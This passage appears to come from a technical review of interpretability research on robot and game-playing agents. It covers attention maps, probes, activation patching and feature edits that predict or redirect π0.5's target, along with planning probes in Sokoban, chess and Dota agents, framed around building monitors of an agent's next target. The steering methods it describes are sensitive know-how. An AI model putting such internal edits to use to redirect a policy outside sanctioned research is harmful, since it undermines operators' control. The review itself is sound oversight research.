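Zhang and colleagues then changed the instruction that the direct pathway carried to the action tokens. In a task with a moved can of soup, the image patches always received the correct instruction. When the action tokens also received it, the gripper closed at the soup's old location in 29 of 50 episodes and reached for the soup in 21. When the action tokens received an instruction for another object, or no instruction, those counts changed to 9 and 41. In a similar task with orange juice, when the action tokens received an instruction for another object, the gripper went to that object's location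 from training in 16 of 50 episodes. It never went there when the action tokens received the original instruction or none.

The pathways aren't perfectly separated. The instruction tokens already contain information from the image, and the image patches may also contribute to a return to a familiar place. Still, the cuts show that one instruction can affect the arm in two opposing ways, and name attention reflects only one of them.

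### Action attention is strongest near the gripper

Action attention is closer to the movement, but its average did not predict the largest change of target in the experiment. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct pathway, the number of reaches for the moved object rose from 29 to 64, but action attention on that object hardly changed at the start of the episode, with a median of 1.04 times its original value.

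Blocking the grounding pathway roughly halved action attention on the object, and the reaches disappeared. Action attention therefore tracked only one of the two changes in behaviour. These measurements average over all heads and layers, so a single well-chosen head could track behaviour better.

Action attention also depends on how far the gripper is from the object. Over 1,378 episodes with objects in different places, action attention fell as this distance grew, particularly in the wrist camera's image, while name attention in the main camera's image stayed high. Action attention is therefore weakest when an early warning would be most useful, and strong action attention may only mean that the gripper is already close to the object.

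Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 may use nearby visual information to refine a movement without reconsidering where to go. Consistent with this, policies reached targets less often when the targets had moved further. In tests with three objects from the Goal suite, π0.5 reached every target that had moved by less than 20 centimetres, 55% of those that had moved 20 to 30 centimetres, and 24% of those that had moved further. π0-FAST reached 80%, 50% and 3% over the same ranges.

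In a small test, Chen and colleagues separated how the arm chooses an object from how it aims. They put another object in the instructed object's usual place, then shifted the replacement by 10 centimetres. In all nine trials, the arm reached for the wrong object and adjusted its path to the shifted position.

### Strengthening the grounding pathway

If π0.5 can find the moved object but the direct pathway pulls it away, shifting the balance between the pathways should help. π0.5 turns random noise into a movement over ten small steps, each following a predicted direction of change v. At each step, Zhang and colleagues' correction replaces v with

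v + a·v_g − b·v_d

where v_g is the part of v that disappears when the main camera's image patches can't attend to object names, and v_d is the part that disappears when the action tokens can't attend to the instruction. They set a to 5 and b to 1. On all ten Object tasks with moved objects, reaches rose from 22.0% to 52.6% of episodes and completed tasks from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%.

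The correction helped with some objects but not others, and how strongly an object's name drew attention to it indicated which. For soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice, attention to the object was always stronger under its own name than under any other, and the correction added 21 to 36 reaches per 50 episodes. For a bottle of barbecue sauce, some other name always drew more attention to the bottle than its own, and the correction added no reaches. Strong attention to an object under its own name seems to indicate that π0.5 can be steered to it, even when the arm wouldn't go there by itself.

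Strengthening the whole instruction works less well, because it also strengthens the instruction shortcut. Fang and colleagues' correction compares the movements predicted with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference, which improved results on LIBERO-CF. When Zhang and colleagues tried it with the soup moved, reaches fell from 21 to 5 of 50, and most grasps landed on the butter that had taken the soup's place.

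### A probe that recovers the instruction

Jiang and colleagues kept ten scenes from the Object suite fixed and asked for each of the other objects in turn. They tested π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and two *world-action models*, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn both to act and to predict how a scene will change. The table shows which object each policy made a committed approach to.

| Policy | Newly requested object | Scene's original target |
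|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |

The results were similar on real robot arms. π0.5 approached the requested object in 10.8% of trials and the original one in 80.8%. GR00T approached them in 4.2% and 94.2% of trials, respectively.

Jiang and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with probes that recovered the requested object almost perfectly. The probes used the averaged activations of the instruction's tokens in π0.5 and GR00T, and they worked both before and after the policies were trained on the robot tasks. But those tokens include the requested object's name, so a probe could score well by recovering the word. A probe that always identified the requested object would have correctly predicted the approached object in 13.0% of π0.5's simulated trials and 1.3% of GR00T's.

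The wording still affected the policies. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated random sentence, π0.5's success on the original Object tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. When they replaced only the object names with random nouns, success was 96.6%. π0.5 seems to need something like a normal instruction, but in these scenes the object's name matters little.

Training on the robot tasks also changed how π0.5 represented the instruction. Jiang and colleagues split the activations into 12 components and measured how much of each one's variation depended on the scene and how much on the requested object. After training, the scene accounted for more of the variation in every component from the second layer onwards, and the requested object for less. This is consistent with the arm's tendency to repeat the scene's task, but it doesn't show that the change caused that tendency.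 A probe can still be accurate after such a change if some combination of activations identifies the object.

### Why the two studies disagree about π0.5

When given a new request, π0.5 usually went to the requested object's training place in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but to the scene's original target in Jiang and colleagues' tests. Part of the difference comes from which objects the requests named. The Object suite has only two training places. The distances in Zhang and colleagues' tests imply that five of the ten objects belong to each, so about two in five of Jiang and colleagues' requests named an object whose training place was where the original target stood. In those trials, going to the requested object's training place also meant going to the original target.

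This overlap is too small to account for the whole difference. The two groups may have used different trained versions of π0.5, and they scored different events. The shortcut a policy takes may therefore depend on details that neither study isolated.

The studies also seem to disagree about name attention. In one case that Jiang and colleagues call representative, they changed the request from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce. Name attention stayed on the tomato sauce, and π0.5 grasped it, so the attention map matched the arm's target while the probe identified the wrong object. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, name attention mostly favoured the requested object while the arm went elsewhere.

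The barbecue sauce is a poor test case because its name did not draw attention to it in Zhang and colleagues' measurements. Name attention may have stayed on the tomato sauce because π0.5 couldn't connect the words "BBQ sauce" with the right bottle, rather than because attention was tracking the arm. The two sauces also appear to have shared a place in training, so either shortcut would have led to the tomato sauce. Repeating the comparison with soup or orange juice, which π0.5 can identify by name, would be more informative. A single picture is weaker evidence than the averages over five scenes, but it shows that name attention sometimes matches the arm's choice when the instruction does not.

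### A readout that followed the behaviour

Chen and colleagues had more success with the keys and values that π0.5's image and instruction tokens pass to the action tokens. They looked at 45 episodes from the Goal suite in which an altered instruction had led the arm to carry out a different task from its training. For each episode, they kept the image fixed and computed these keys and values for the altered instruction and for each of the suite's ten training instructions. The readout chose the training task whose keys and values were most similar to those for the altered instruction.

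The arm carried out that task in 34 of the 45 episodes, and the correct task was among the top three in 43. Comparing the words of the instructions, without using the network, gave the right answer in 22. The internal state therefore contained information about the arm's behaviour beyond similarities in wording. When the comparison mixed images from different scenes, the readout was right in only 7 episodes, so it depends heavily on having a matching image for each candidate.

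Chen and colleagues chose these 45 episodes because the arm had switched to another trained task, so the result is hard to apply to ordinary use. Always guessing the scene's original task would be wrong in all 45 by construction, but right in 52% of the full set of 381 episodes. The test also doesn't show how often the readout would wrongly predict a switch when the arm continued with the original task or followed the new instruction. A monitor would have to distinguish these cases before the outcome was known.

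The probe on the instruction's tokens tracks the instruction, and so does π0.5's name attention for most objects. Of the readouts in these studies, only Chen and colleagues' comparison of internal states tracked behaviour over a set of episodes where behaviour and instruction differed. Action attention is in between, since it responds to the object near the arm but does not always reflect a change in where the arm will go.

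None of these studies tested the attention head used in KNOWS. The moved-object episodes would be a good test, because π0.5 closed on whatever stood at the old place in about 120 of 200 episodes and on the moved object in only about 40. If the head tracks the arm, then before the gripper gets close, it should point to the object at the old place in roughly the same episodes where the gripper closes on that object, instead of pointing to the moved object almost every time.

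## Does changing the internal signal change the target?

Even a readout that predicted the arm's target in every conflict test might only reflect something that accompanies the choice without causing it. To test whether the policy uses a signal, researchers change the signal, keep the image and instruction the same, and check whether the target changes. In two experiments described earlier, Li and colleagues redirected GazeVLA by moving its gaze point, and Zhang, Li and colleagues changed where π0.5 reached by blocking the pathways from the instruction.

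### What an edit can and cannot show

If editing the network's internal activity redirects the agent, that activity can affect the target. It may not be what normally determines the target, because an edit can put the network in a state it never enters on its own. Suppose an edit meant to send an arm to a bowl works in 18 of 20 trials. If random edits of the same size send the arm to the bowl in only 1 of 20 trials, the content of the edit matters. If they send it there in 15 of 20, the arm may tend to go to the bowl whenever the policy is disturbed.

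An edit that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because it may have been too narrow or used the wrong direction. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) describes patching in vision-language models between pictures such as a yellow banana and a blue one. Patching only the last token left 90% to 98% of the answers unchanged, but patching the whole sequence had a much larger effect. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports an attempt to steer π0.5 towards red or yellow chips by adding vectors associated with colour words. In ten trials per condition, the results overlapped with those of random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better, so the policy could use colour, but this edit didn't change the internal signal it uses to do so.

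### Cheese-tracking channels in a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of retargeting in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using a small network that moves a mouse through a maze. They chose this network because it had learned an ambiguous goal. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. In 5,239 mazes where the two routes diverged, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

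About halfway through the network, the activity forms 128 grids, or channels, of 16 × 16 numbers. The researchers identified by eye 11 channels with high activity at the cheese's position, then replaced the activity in these channels with activity from other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the agent mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

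Mini and colleagues also redirected the agent by setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, at the grid position matching a chosen square. The agent often went to that square and ignored the real cheese. To measure this effect across whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading straight to it. In 13 × 13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

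These probabilities are not success rates, because an agent that made each correct move with a probability of 0.65 would follow a ten-move path exactly only about 1.3% of the time, though it could still arrive by a less direct route. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also have tracked its location.

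Some edits worked in only one direction. The researchers computed the difference in activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

The cheese channels influence the agent, but they would be a poor guide to its next target because they mark the cheese's location even when the agent is heading for the corner. If they do so in every maze, treating the marked square as the target would be right 71.4% of the time, the same as always guessing the cheese. A simple formula based on three distances in the maze, with no access to the network, was right 82.4% of the time. Researchers have since made similar edits in networks that play Sokoban and chess.

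### Which tokens carry the target's location

For a robot, a signal of the target's location would be more useful than a signal of the requested object. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) separates the two by patching three VLAs (π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot). The researchers arranged each of 13 pairs of household objects in two layouts, with their positions swapped, and requested either object in each scene.

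Suppose the original run has an apple on the left, a banana on the right and a request for the apple. The table shows where the arm should go after a patch from another run, depending on what information the copied activity carries.

| Run that supplies the activity | If it carries the layout | If it carries the requested object | If it carries the target's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana requested, objects exchanged | Right | Right | Left |
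| Banana requested, same layout | Left | Right | Right |
| Apple requested, objects exchanged | Right | Left | Right |

Each column has a different pattern, so the three patches together show what the activity carries. The researchers measured the effect on the planned path of the hand as

E = ⟨τ_patch − τ_o, τ_ref − τ_o⟩ ÷ ‖τ_ref − τ_o‖²

where τ_o is the original path, τ_patch is the path after the patch, and τ_ref is the path the policy plans when the instruction requests the other object. If the reference path is 20 centimetres to the right of the original and the patch moves the path 14 centimetres that way, E is 0.7. The study gives averages of E and does not count redirected reaches. An average of 0.7 could mean that every path moved 70% of the way, or that 70% of the paths moved all the way.

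The largest effects came from a narrow band of layers. In MolmoBot, which has 36 layers, replacing what the action module reads from layer 24 moved the path more than half of the way, and replacing layers 23 to 25 moved it almost 70%. In π0.5, the best single layer moved the path over 35% and the best three adjacent layers over 70%. In MolmoAct2, the corresponding figures were nearly 30% and just over 40%. When the target's location was the same in both runs, as in the first row of the table, E stayed within 0.022 of zero. The action module therefore seems to read the target's location from this band, after earlier layers have combined the request with the layout.

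Patches in those earlier layers support this account. At first, the image tokens carry the layout and the object's name carries the request. The location appears later, partly in words that have nothing to do with space. In layer 18 of MolmoAct2, patching just four tokens (the object's name, a full stop and two occurrences of "the") kept 89% of the effect of patching all the text. In π0.5, where image tokens can attend to the instruction, the middle layers also hold the location in the image tokens. A readout restricted to the object's name could miss the location.

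To test whether the band is sufficient for whole tasks, the researchers trained a version of π0.5 whose action tokens could read only layers 14 to 16. It completed 67 of 100 real tasks, compared with 64 for a version that could read all 18 layers. A version of MolmoBot that read only layers 23 to 25 also matched the original, averaging 46.7% success over 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9% for the original. Patching everything outside the band also moved the path, so the unrestricted policies do use other layers to some extent.

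The patches cover only the first moment of an episode and two possible locations, and they use the policy's response to a new request as the reference. If an arm did not follow its instruction and returned to a familiar place, the band might hold the location of either that place or the requested object. The study did not test which.

### How deep can an edit to the goal go?

In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) examined how far into π0.5 an edit to the instruction's activity still works. They left the text unchanged and edited only the activity of the words that identify the goal. For example, they changed "stove" to "wooden cabinet" internally to see whether the arm would take the bowl from the cabinet instead of the one from the stove. They chose scenes where π0.5 rarely succeeded without an instruction, so success depended on the instruction.

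Their main tool was a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They switched off the 16 features most specific to the original goal word and switched on the 16 most specific to the new one. The table shows in how many of 20 trials the agent completed the new task after an edit in layer 0, the first layer. The random column gives the range over three random choices of features.

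| Original goal → new goal | Chosen features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Stove → cabinet | 20 | 0 |
| Cabinet → stove | 8 | 0 |
| Soup → dressing | 20 | 0–1 |
| Cream cheese → soup | 19 | 5–14 |
| Ketchup → barbecue sauce | 20 | 0–1 |
| Butter → tomato sauce | 16 | 3–4 |

The edits clearly redirected the arm in most scenes. The cream cheese result is less convincing because one random choice of features also worked in 14 of 20 trials. Changing the number of features had unpredictable effects. Using all the eligible features, up to 64 per word, raised the number of successful trials from 8 to 20 for the cabinet-to-stove edit but lowered it from 20 to 0 for the soup-to-dressing edit.

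Simpler edits worked about as well. In both bowl scenes, copying in the goal word's whole activity from a run with the other instruction redirected the arm in 10 of 10 trials, whether in layer 0 or layer 5. Adding twice the average difference between the two words' activity worked in 8 to 10 of 10 trials, while adding random vectors of the same length never did.

Perales Valdes and Garg patched one layer at a time and found that edits to the goal word remained effective through layer 6 when the word gave a location, but only through layer 2 when it named an object. Patching the whole instruction barely extended this range. When they also patched the camera tokens, the edits remained effective through layer 13, so the goal had apparently spread from the words into the image tokens.

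This limit agrees well with the band found in the causal analysis, layers 14 to 16. An edit to the output of layer 13 affects what the action tokens read from layer 14 onwards, so it covers the whole band. A later edit misses part of it.

### Goal selection and movement in six policies

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports more than 420,000 episodes with five VLAs and with ACT, a small policy that takes no instructions, run partly to test how much the instruction matters compared with the scene. The table shows success rates with the correct instruction and with none. In LIBERO's Goal suite, the scene doesn't reveal the task.

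| Policy | Object suite, correct | Object suite, none | Goal suite, correct | Goal suite, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |

All four depended on the instruction much more when the scene was ambiguous. SmolVLA, the fifth, fell from 89% to zero on the Object suite without an instruction, but only from 85% to 82% on easy tasks from another benchmark. How much a policy relies on the instruction therefore depends on the policy and its training. π0.5 carried out 29 of 30 tasks after an instruction *not* to do them, so a policy can need an instruction without understanding it. Probes could still identify the instruction type with over 99% accuracy in every VLA.

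Grant and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that selects the goal. They replaced the instruction with filler words and edited the vision-language part at the instruction's positions. With no edit, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes. Adding one vector in layer 2 raised this to 113, compared with 139 for the real instruction. The model completed the chosen task in only 6 episodes with a random vector and 2 with an edit for another task. Suitable edits also restored the goal in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action module.

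These edits worked in layers 2 and 5 of π0.5, after a pilot had failed in layers 9 and 13. Yet a classifier identified the goal with 76% accuracy from layer 13 and only 56% from layer 0. Choosing a layer by decoding accuracy would therefore have led the researchers to one where editing the instruction tokens had failed. The edits also supplied a goal where there was none, which is easier than overriding a competing instruction, as Perales Valdes and Garg's edits did.

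Grant and colleagues recorded the action module's activity during one task and wrote it into the last two layers while the arm faced a different task. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, π0.5's movements were closer to those of the recorded task. On a real arm, the same edit made the arm perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials when the tasks were swapped in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. The arm never performed the recorded task without the edit. When the researchers moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

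Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy learns movement programs tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The trials in which unedited policies returned to an object's old place are better evidence that policies remember positions than the results of overwriting the last layer of π0.5's action module. π0.5 computes its movement directly from that layer, so overwriting it is close to playing back a recorded movement, which would also miss an object that had been moved.

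The edits also put the network in a state it would not normally enter. In one test, only 0.4% of the injected samples in layer 16 were within the range that covered 95% of natural ones. Random activity of the same size was at least as far outside that range, but it brought the movements closer to the recorded task in only 45.5% of 200 episodes, about what would be expected by chance. The recorded content therefore caused the effect.

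Results for the other policies were less clear. The rate was 52% for SmolVLA and 57% for GR00T. For X-VLA it was 39.5%, or 99.8% when the researchers excluded steps at which the movements resembled both tasks about equally. In SmolVLA, edits to the action module sent the arm to the wrong places, while edits to the vision-language part mostly made it stall. This suggests the vision-language part selects the goal and the action module produces the movement, though the evidence for that split is most direct in SmolVLA.

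### Testing which parts of the image matter

Activation patching is slow because each layer and token needs a separate run. A common shortcut estimates all the effects at once from gradients. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) found that these estimates closely matched patching results in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, so estimates for π0.5 need to be checked by patching.

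Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, intervene on the image instead of the network's activity. Their method blurs a random selection of patches, records how much the predicted movement changes, and repeats this with 100 different selections. A patch's score is approximately

S(i) = average of ‖a_masked − a‖² over the selections that hide patch i

where a is the original movement and a_masked the movement with patches hidden. The scores don't show which internal activity carried the effect.

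To test the scores, the researchers altered irrelevant parts of the image in three ways and checked whether the score maps changed most when the movement did. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for attention maps. The researchers also computed the share of the highest-scoring patches that lay on irrelevant regions, such as backgrounds and distractors. Across 41 tasks and five random seeds, this share had a correlation of −0.77 with π0.5's success rate.

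That correlation includes both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. An unfamiliar task could both lower success and make the policy more sensitive to the background, without either causing the other. The −0.77 was also the strongest of five results, each using a different cut-off for the highest-scoring patches.

The method has other problems as a readout of the next target. It marks the robot's own arm as relevant and, like other saliency maps, can highlight obstacles. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also warn that the scores can fail when several different movements are reasonable, such as when either of two mugs would do. Each map takes 5.18 seconds to compute, versus 0.079 seconds for an ordinary prediction, so they recommend the method for analysis after the event.

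### Where a readout of the target has causal support

In π0.5, the evidence best supports reading the target's location from the information that action tokens receive from image and instruction tokens in layers 14 to 16 of 18. Editing the goal word's representation in layers 0 to 6 can also redirect the arm, but this early activity mostly represents the request, which predicts the target poorly when the arm follows a habit. A readout at the end of the action module would only recover the planned movement, which the policy already outputs.

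Chen and colleagues predicted most switches to another task from the keys and values in this same connection between the vision-language part and the action tokens, so there is also some evidence that this information tracks behaviour.

There is less evidence that the attention head in KNOWS affects the arm's target. The head is in layer 12, and the version of π0.5 that could read only layers 14 to 16 performed just as well without any action attention to the image in layer 12. That version had extra training to adapt to the restriction, so the original π0.5 may still use the head. Nobody has reported switching the head off or moving its attention to another object to see whether the arm's target changes. Even if the target didn't change, the head might still predict it.

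## Can probes read the planned subgoals of game-playing and driving agents?

Many of the robot readouts could score well just by repeating the instruction. But an agent in a puzzle game isn't told which box to push next, so researchers usually label each moment with what the agent went on to do. They can also run as many episodes as they like. With these advantages, probes have recovered planned moves accurately in Sokoban and chess, with more mixed results elsewhere. The chess research also found thousands of positions where a probe can recover a plan that the network does not follow.

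### Training a probe and checking it

To train a subgoal probe, a researcher runs the agent for many episodes and saves its activations at every step. Once an episode is over, the researcher goes back and labels each step with what the agent did later, such as which way it next pushed a box. A linear probe then turns the activations g at one step into a probability for each label k:

p(k) = softmax(wₖ · g)

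Training adjusts the vectors wₖ, one for each label, until the correct labels get high probabilities. For example, if g is (2, 1) and the vectors for "left" and "right" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the scores are 2 and 1. The probe then gives "left" a probability of 73% and "right" 27%. After training, the researcher tests the probe on new episodes.

A good score on new episodes does not show that the agent's network computed the subgoal, because the probe may have learned to compute it itself. The control task with random labels, described earlier, checks for this. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed it for language in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, giving each word a fixed random label.

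A probe may also succeed because the information was already in the input. Even a network with random weights passes on a scrambled copy of its input, so researchers train a second probe on an untrained copy of the network and compare the scores. Training a probe on the raw observation tests this more directly.

Both comparisons are less demanding than one against a good outside predictor. A person or a search program looking at the same board can search for a route through a maze, which a linear probe can't do.

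### Where the boxes will go in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Its network has no built-in search procedure, but it runs three rounds of computation before every move. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers in memory for each square of the board. The agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

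For each square, the probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, or that the agent never would. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. A probe that read only the 32 numbers for one square had 160 weights, too few to memorise much. The table gives F1 scores for predicting box pushes.

| Probe input | Up | Down | Left | Right | Never |
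|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation, one square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Observation, 3 × 3 squares | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Overall accuracy would be misleading because most squares are never involved in a push, and even a probe with almost no useful information does well on those squares, as the "never" column shows. On the four directions, probes on the agent's memory did far better than probes on the observation.

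A small patch of the board is a weak baseline, however, because it leaves out most of the walls, boxes and targets. When Chung and colleagues gave their predictors the whole board, adding the internal activity of an agent of this design improved predictions moderately at best. A strong predictor without access to that activity may therefore recover much of what the probe reads.

The probes also recover a map of routes for all the boxes, but they don't show which box comes next. Bush and colleagues trained other probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes took a layer's whole memory as input and had 10,240 weights, but they only slightly outperformed probes trained on the observation. The agent seems to store its plan by place rather than by time, so a probe trained on the wrong kind of label can miss a plan that another probe decodes easily.

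The decoded plan can also change before the agent acts on it. In 200 specially designed levels, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it onto that target blocks the way to another box inside. The agent failed all of these levels at its normal pace but solved most of them when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps first. In the examples shown, the decoded plan at first included the bad push, and it changed only when the route traced back from the far end of the corridor reached the mouth. A reading at the first step would have correctly described the plan at that moment but predicted the wrong next move.

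### Changing the Sokoban plan

To test whether the plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. They compared these edits with random vectors of similar length, using 200 levels for each kind of route.

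| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors clearly did better than random vectors, but random vectors still worked in about 30% of cases in most conditions. The 56.2% for boxes in layer 1 is therefore less impressive than it looks on its own.

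Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that much of the plan in a network of this design is readable without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels (32 in each layer) by hand and identified 59 that mark paths. For example, one channel is active on the squares from which a box will move right. Editing the box channels made the agent take a different action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for edits using a probe's vectors. For channels that mark the agent's own path, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%.

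When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The path channels therefore matter more, even when the same number of channels is erased. The researchers saw the same general pattern in four more networks they trained from different starting points.

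These channels contain some of the timing information that was hard to read with a probe. Short-term channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels predict moves beyond that. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel marks the second crossing well in advance, while the matching short-term channel becomes active only after the first box has passed. Comparing the two kinds of channel could help a monitor distinguish the next push from a later one.

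### Future moves in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of future moves in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. This network chooses a move from the current position without an outside search program. It is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

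They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. Each puzzle has one best line of play. The first move is Leela's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's again. The probe predicted where the third move would land, scoring each square y by

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁) + c

where h_y is the activity on square y, h₁ is the activity on the square where the first move lands, U and V are learned matrices, and c is a learned constant. After layer 12 of 15, the probe found the right square 92% of the time. A probe on an untrained copy of the network managed 15%. That is well above the 1.6% expected from choosing squares at random, so some of the answer is available without anything the network learned.

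Jenner and colleagues then used activation patching to check whether Leela uses this information. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, and copied activity from the changed position into the original run one square at a time. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would lower a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares unrelated to the change or to these two moves would lower it only to about 37% on average.

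The choice of puzzles limits these results. The labels came from each puzzle's solution, which matches Leela's play only because the researchers discarded the puzzles it failed. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the first two moves landed on the same square, usually because Leela sacrificed a piece and the opponent took it. This was true of 47% of puzzles before filtering, and the effects were weaker when the two moves landed on different squares.

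*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probe accuracy fell for moves further ahead and was low for the seventh, though still better than on an untrained network. The influence of the fifth move ranged from strong to barely noticeable, depending on which squares the moves shared. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made Leela choose the other. Leela's activity can therefore include moves from a line that it rejects, much as the Atari agent attended to corridors it then avoided.

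### Plans that the chess network does not follow

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied positions in which Leela chooses the wrong move. They passed each layer's activity through the final move-selecting step to see which move the network would have played if it had stopped at that layer. They found 8,648 *forgotten puzzles*, in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct first move but the full network played a different one.

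Probes could still read later moves of the correct line in forgotten puzzles, identifying the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. But Leela did not play the first move of that line, so the probe decoded a continuation that never happened. Patching showed that this information still influenced the probability of the correct move, though not enough to make Leela choose it. A signal can therefore causally influence an agent's output without predicting its choice.

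The last layers seem to favour safe play. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and Leela mostly played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues edited layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles but failed some others that it had solved before the edit.

In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, of which Leela solved 88.6%, the published figures imply that only about 450 were forgotten. But testing a probe only on solved puzzles would not reveal them. Leela's final output would be a better predictor of its next move than the probe, and a decoded third move should be trusted only when Leela actually plays the first move of that line.

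### Objectives in Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's bases, with matches averaging about 40 minutes. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small networks to predict coming events from the memory of OpenAI Five, an agent that played the game at a professional level. These events included destroying a tower or reaching part of the map. The label for an event at time t was

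y(t) = max(γ · y(t + 1), x(t))

where x(t) is 1 just before the event and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The label rises towards 1 as the event approaches. At the agent's rate of about 7.5 steps per second, it would be 0.47 ninety seconds before a tower fell and 0.78 thirty seconds before. The agent trained on 34-second slices of play, so for events beyond the end of a slice, the small networks learned from their own current predictions.

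Raiman and colleagues tested the predictions on 1,000 games that the agent played against itself, and found evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. Predictions generally improved as the agent's training progressed. In a match against the world champions, the readout predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to carry it out. In another, it predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy's base until an enemy came to defend it.

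This evidence is weaker than the Sokoban results because Raiman and colleagues report no comparison with predictions from the raw observation. A spectator can often guess the next tower from where the players are standing. The small networks were also non-linear, so they could have computed some of the answer themselves.

The probes also predicted events the agent didn't choose, such as which buildings the enemy would destroy and when a character would die. In one sequence, they predicted a death that the character then narrowly escaped. OpenAI Five's memory evidently contains information about what is likely to happen as well as what the agent is trying to do, and a correct prediction doesn't show which kind of information the probe used.

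### Subgoals in a gridworld

A probe's accuracy can be far lower even in a simple game. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained a six-layer transformer on recordings of expert agents moving around a 7 × 7 grid. Each expert visited coloured squares in a set order. Each of the four possible subgoals was a pair of colours to visit in turn. The transformer had to predict the expert's next action without being told the order.

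Linear probes on the transformer's activity identified the expert's current subgoal about 30% of the time in early layers and about 50% from roughly the middle of the network onward. A fair baseline is higher than the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four subgoals, because in the 16 training tasks the subgoals already completed leave only two possibilities for the next one. Someone who knew the tasks could guess among four options for the first subgoal and between two for the second and third. If all three took equally long, these guesses would be right about 42% of the time, without using the direction in which the expert was moving.

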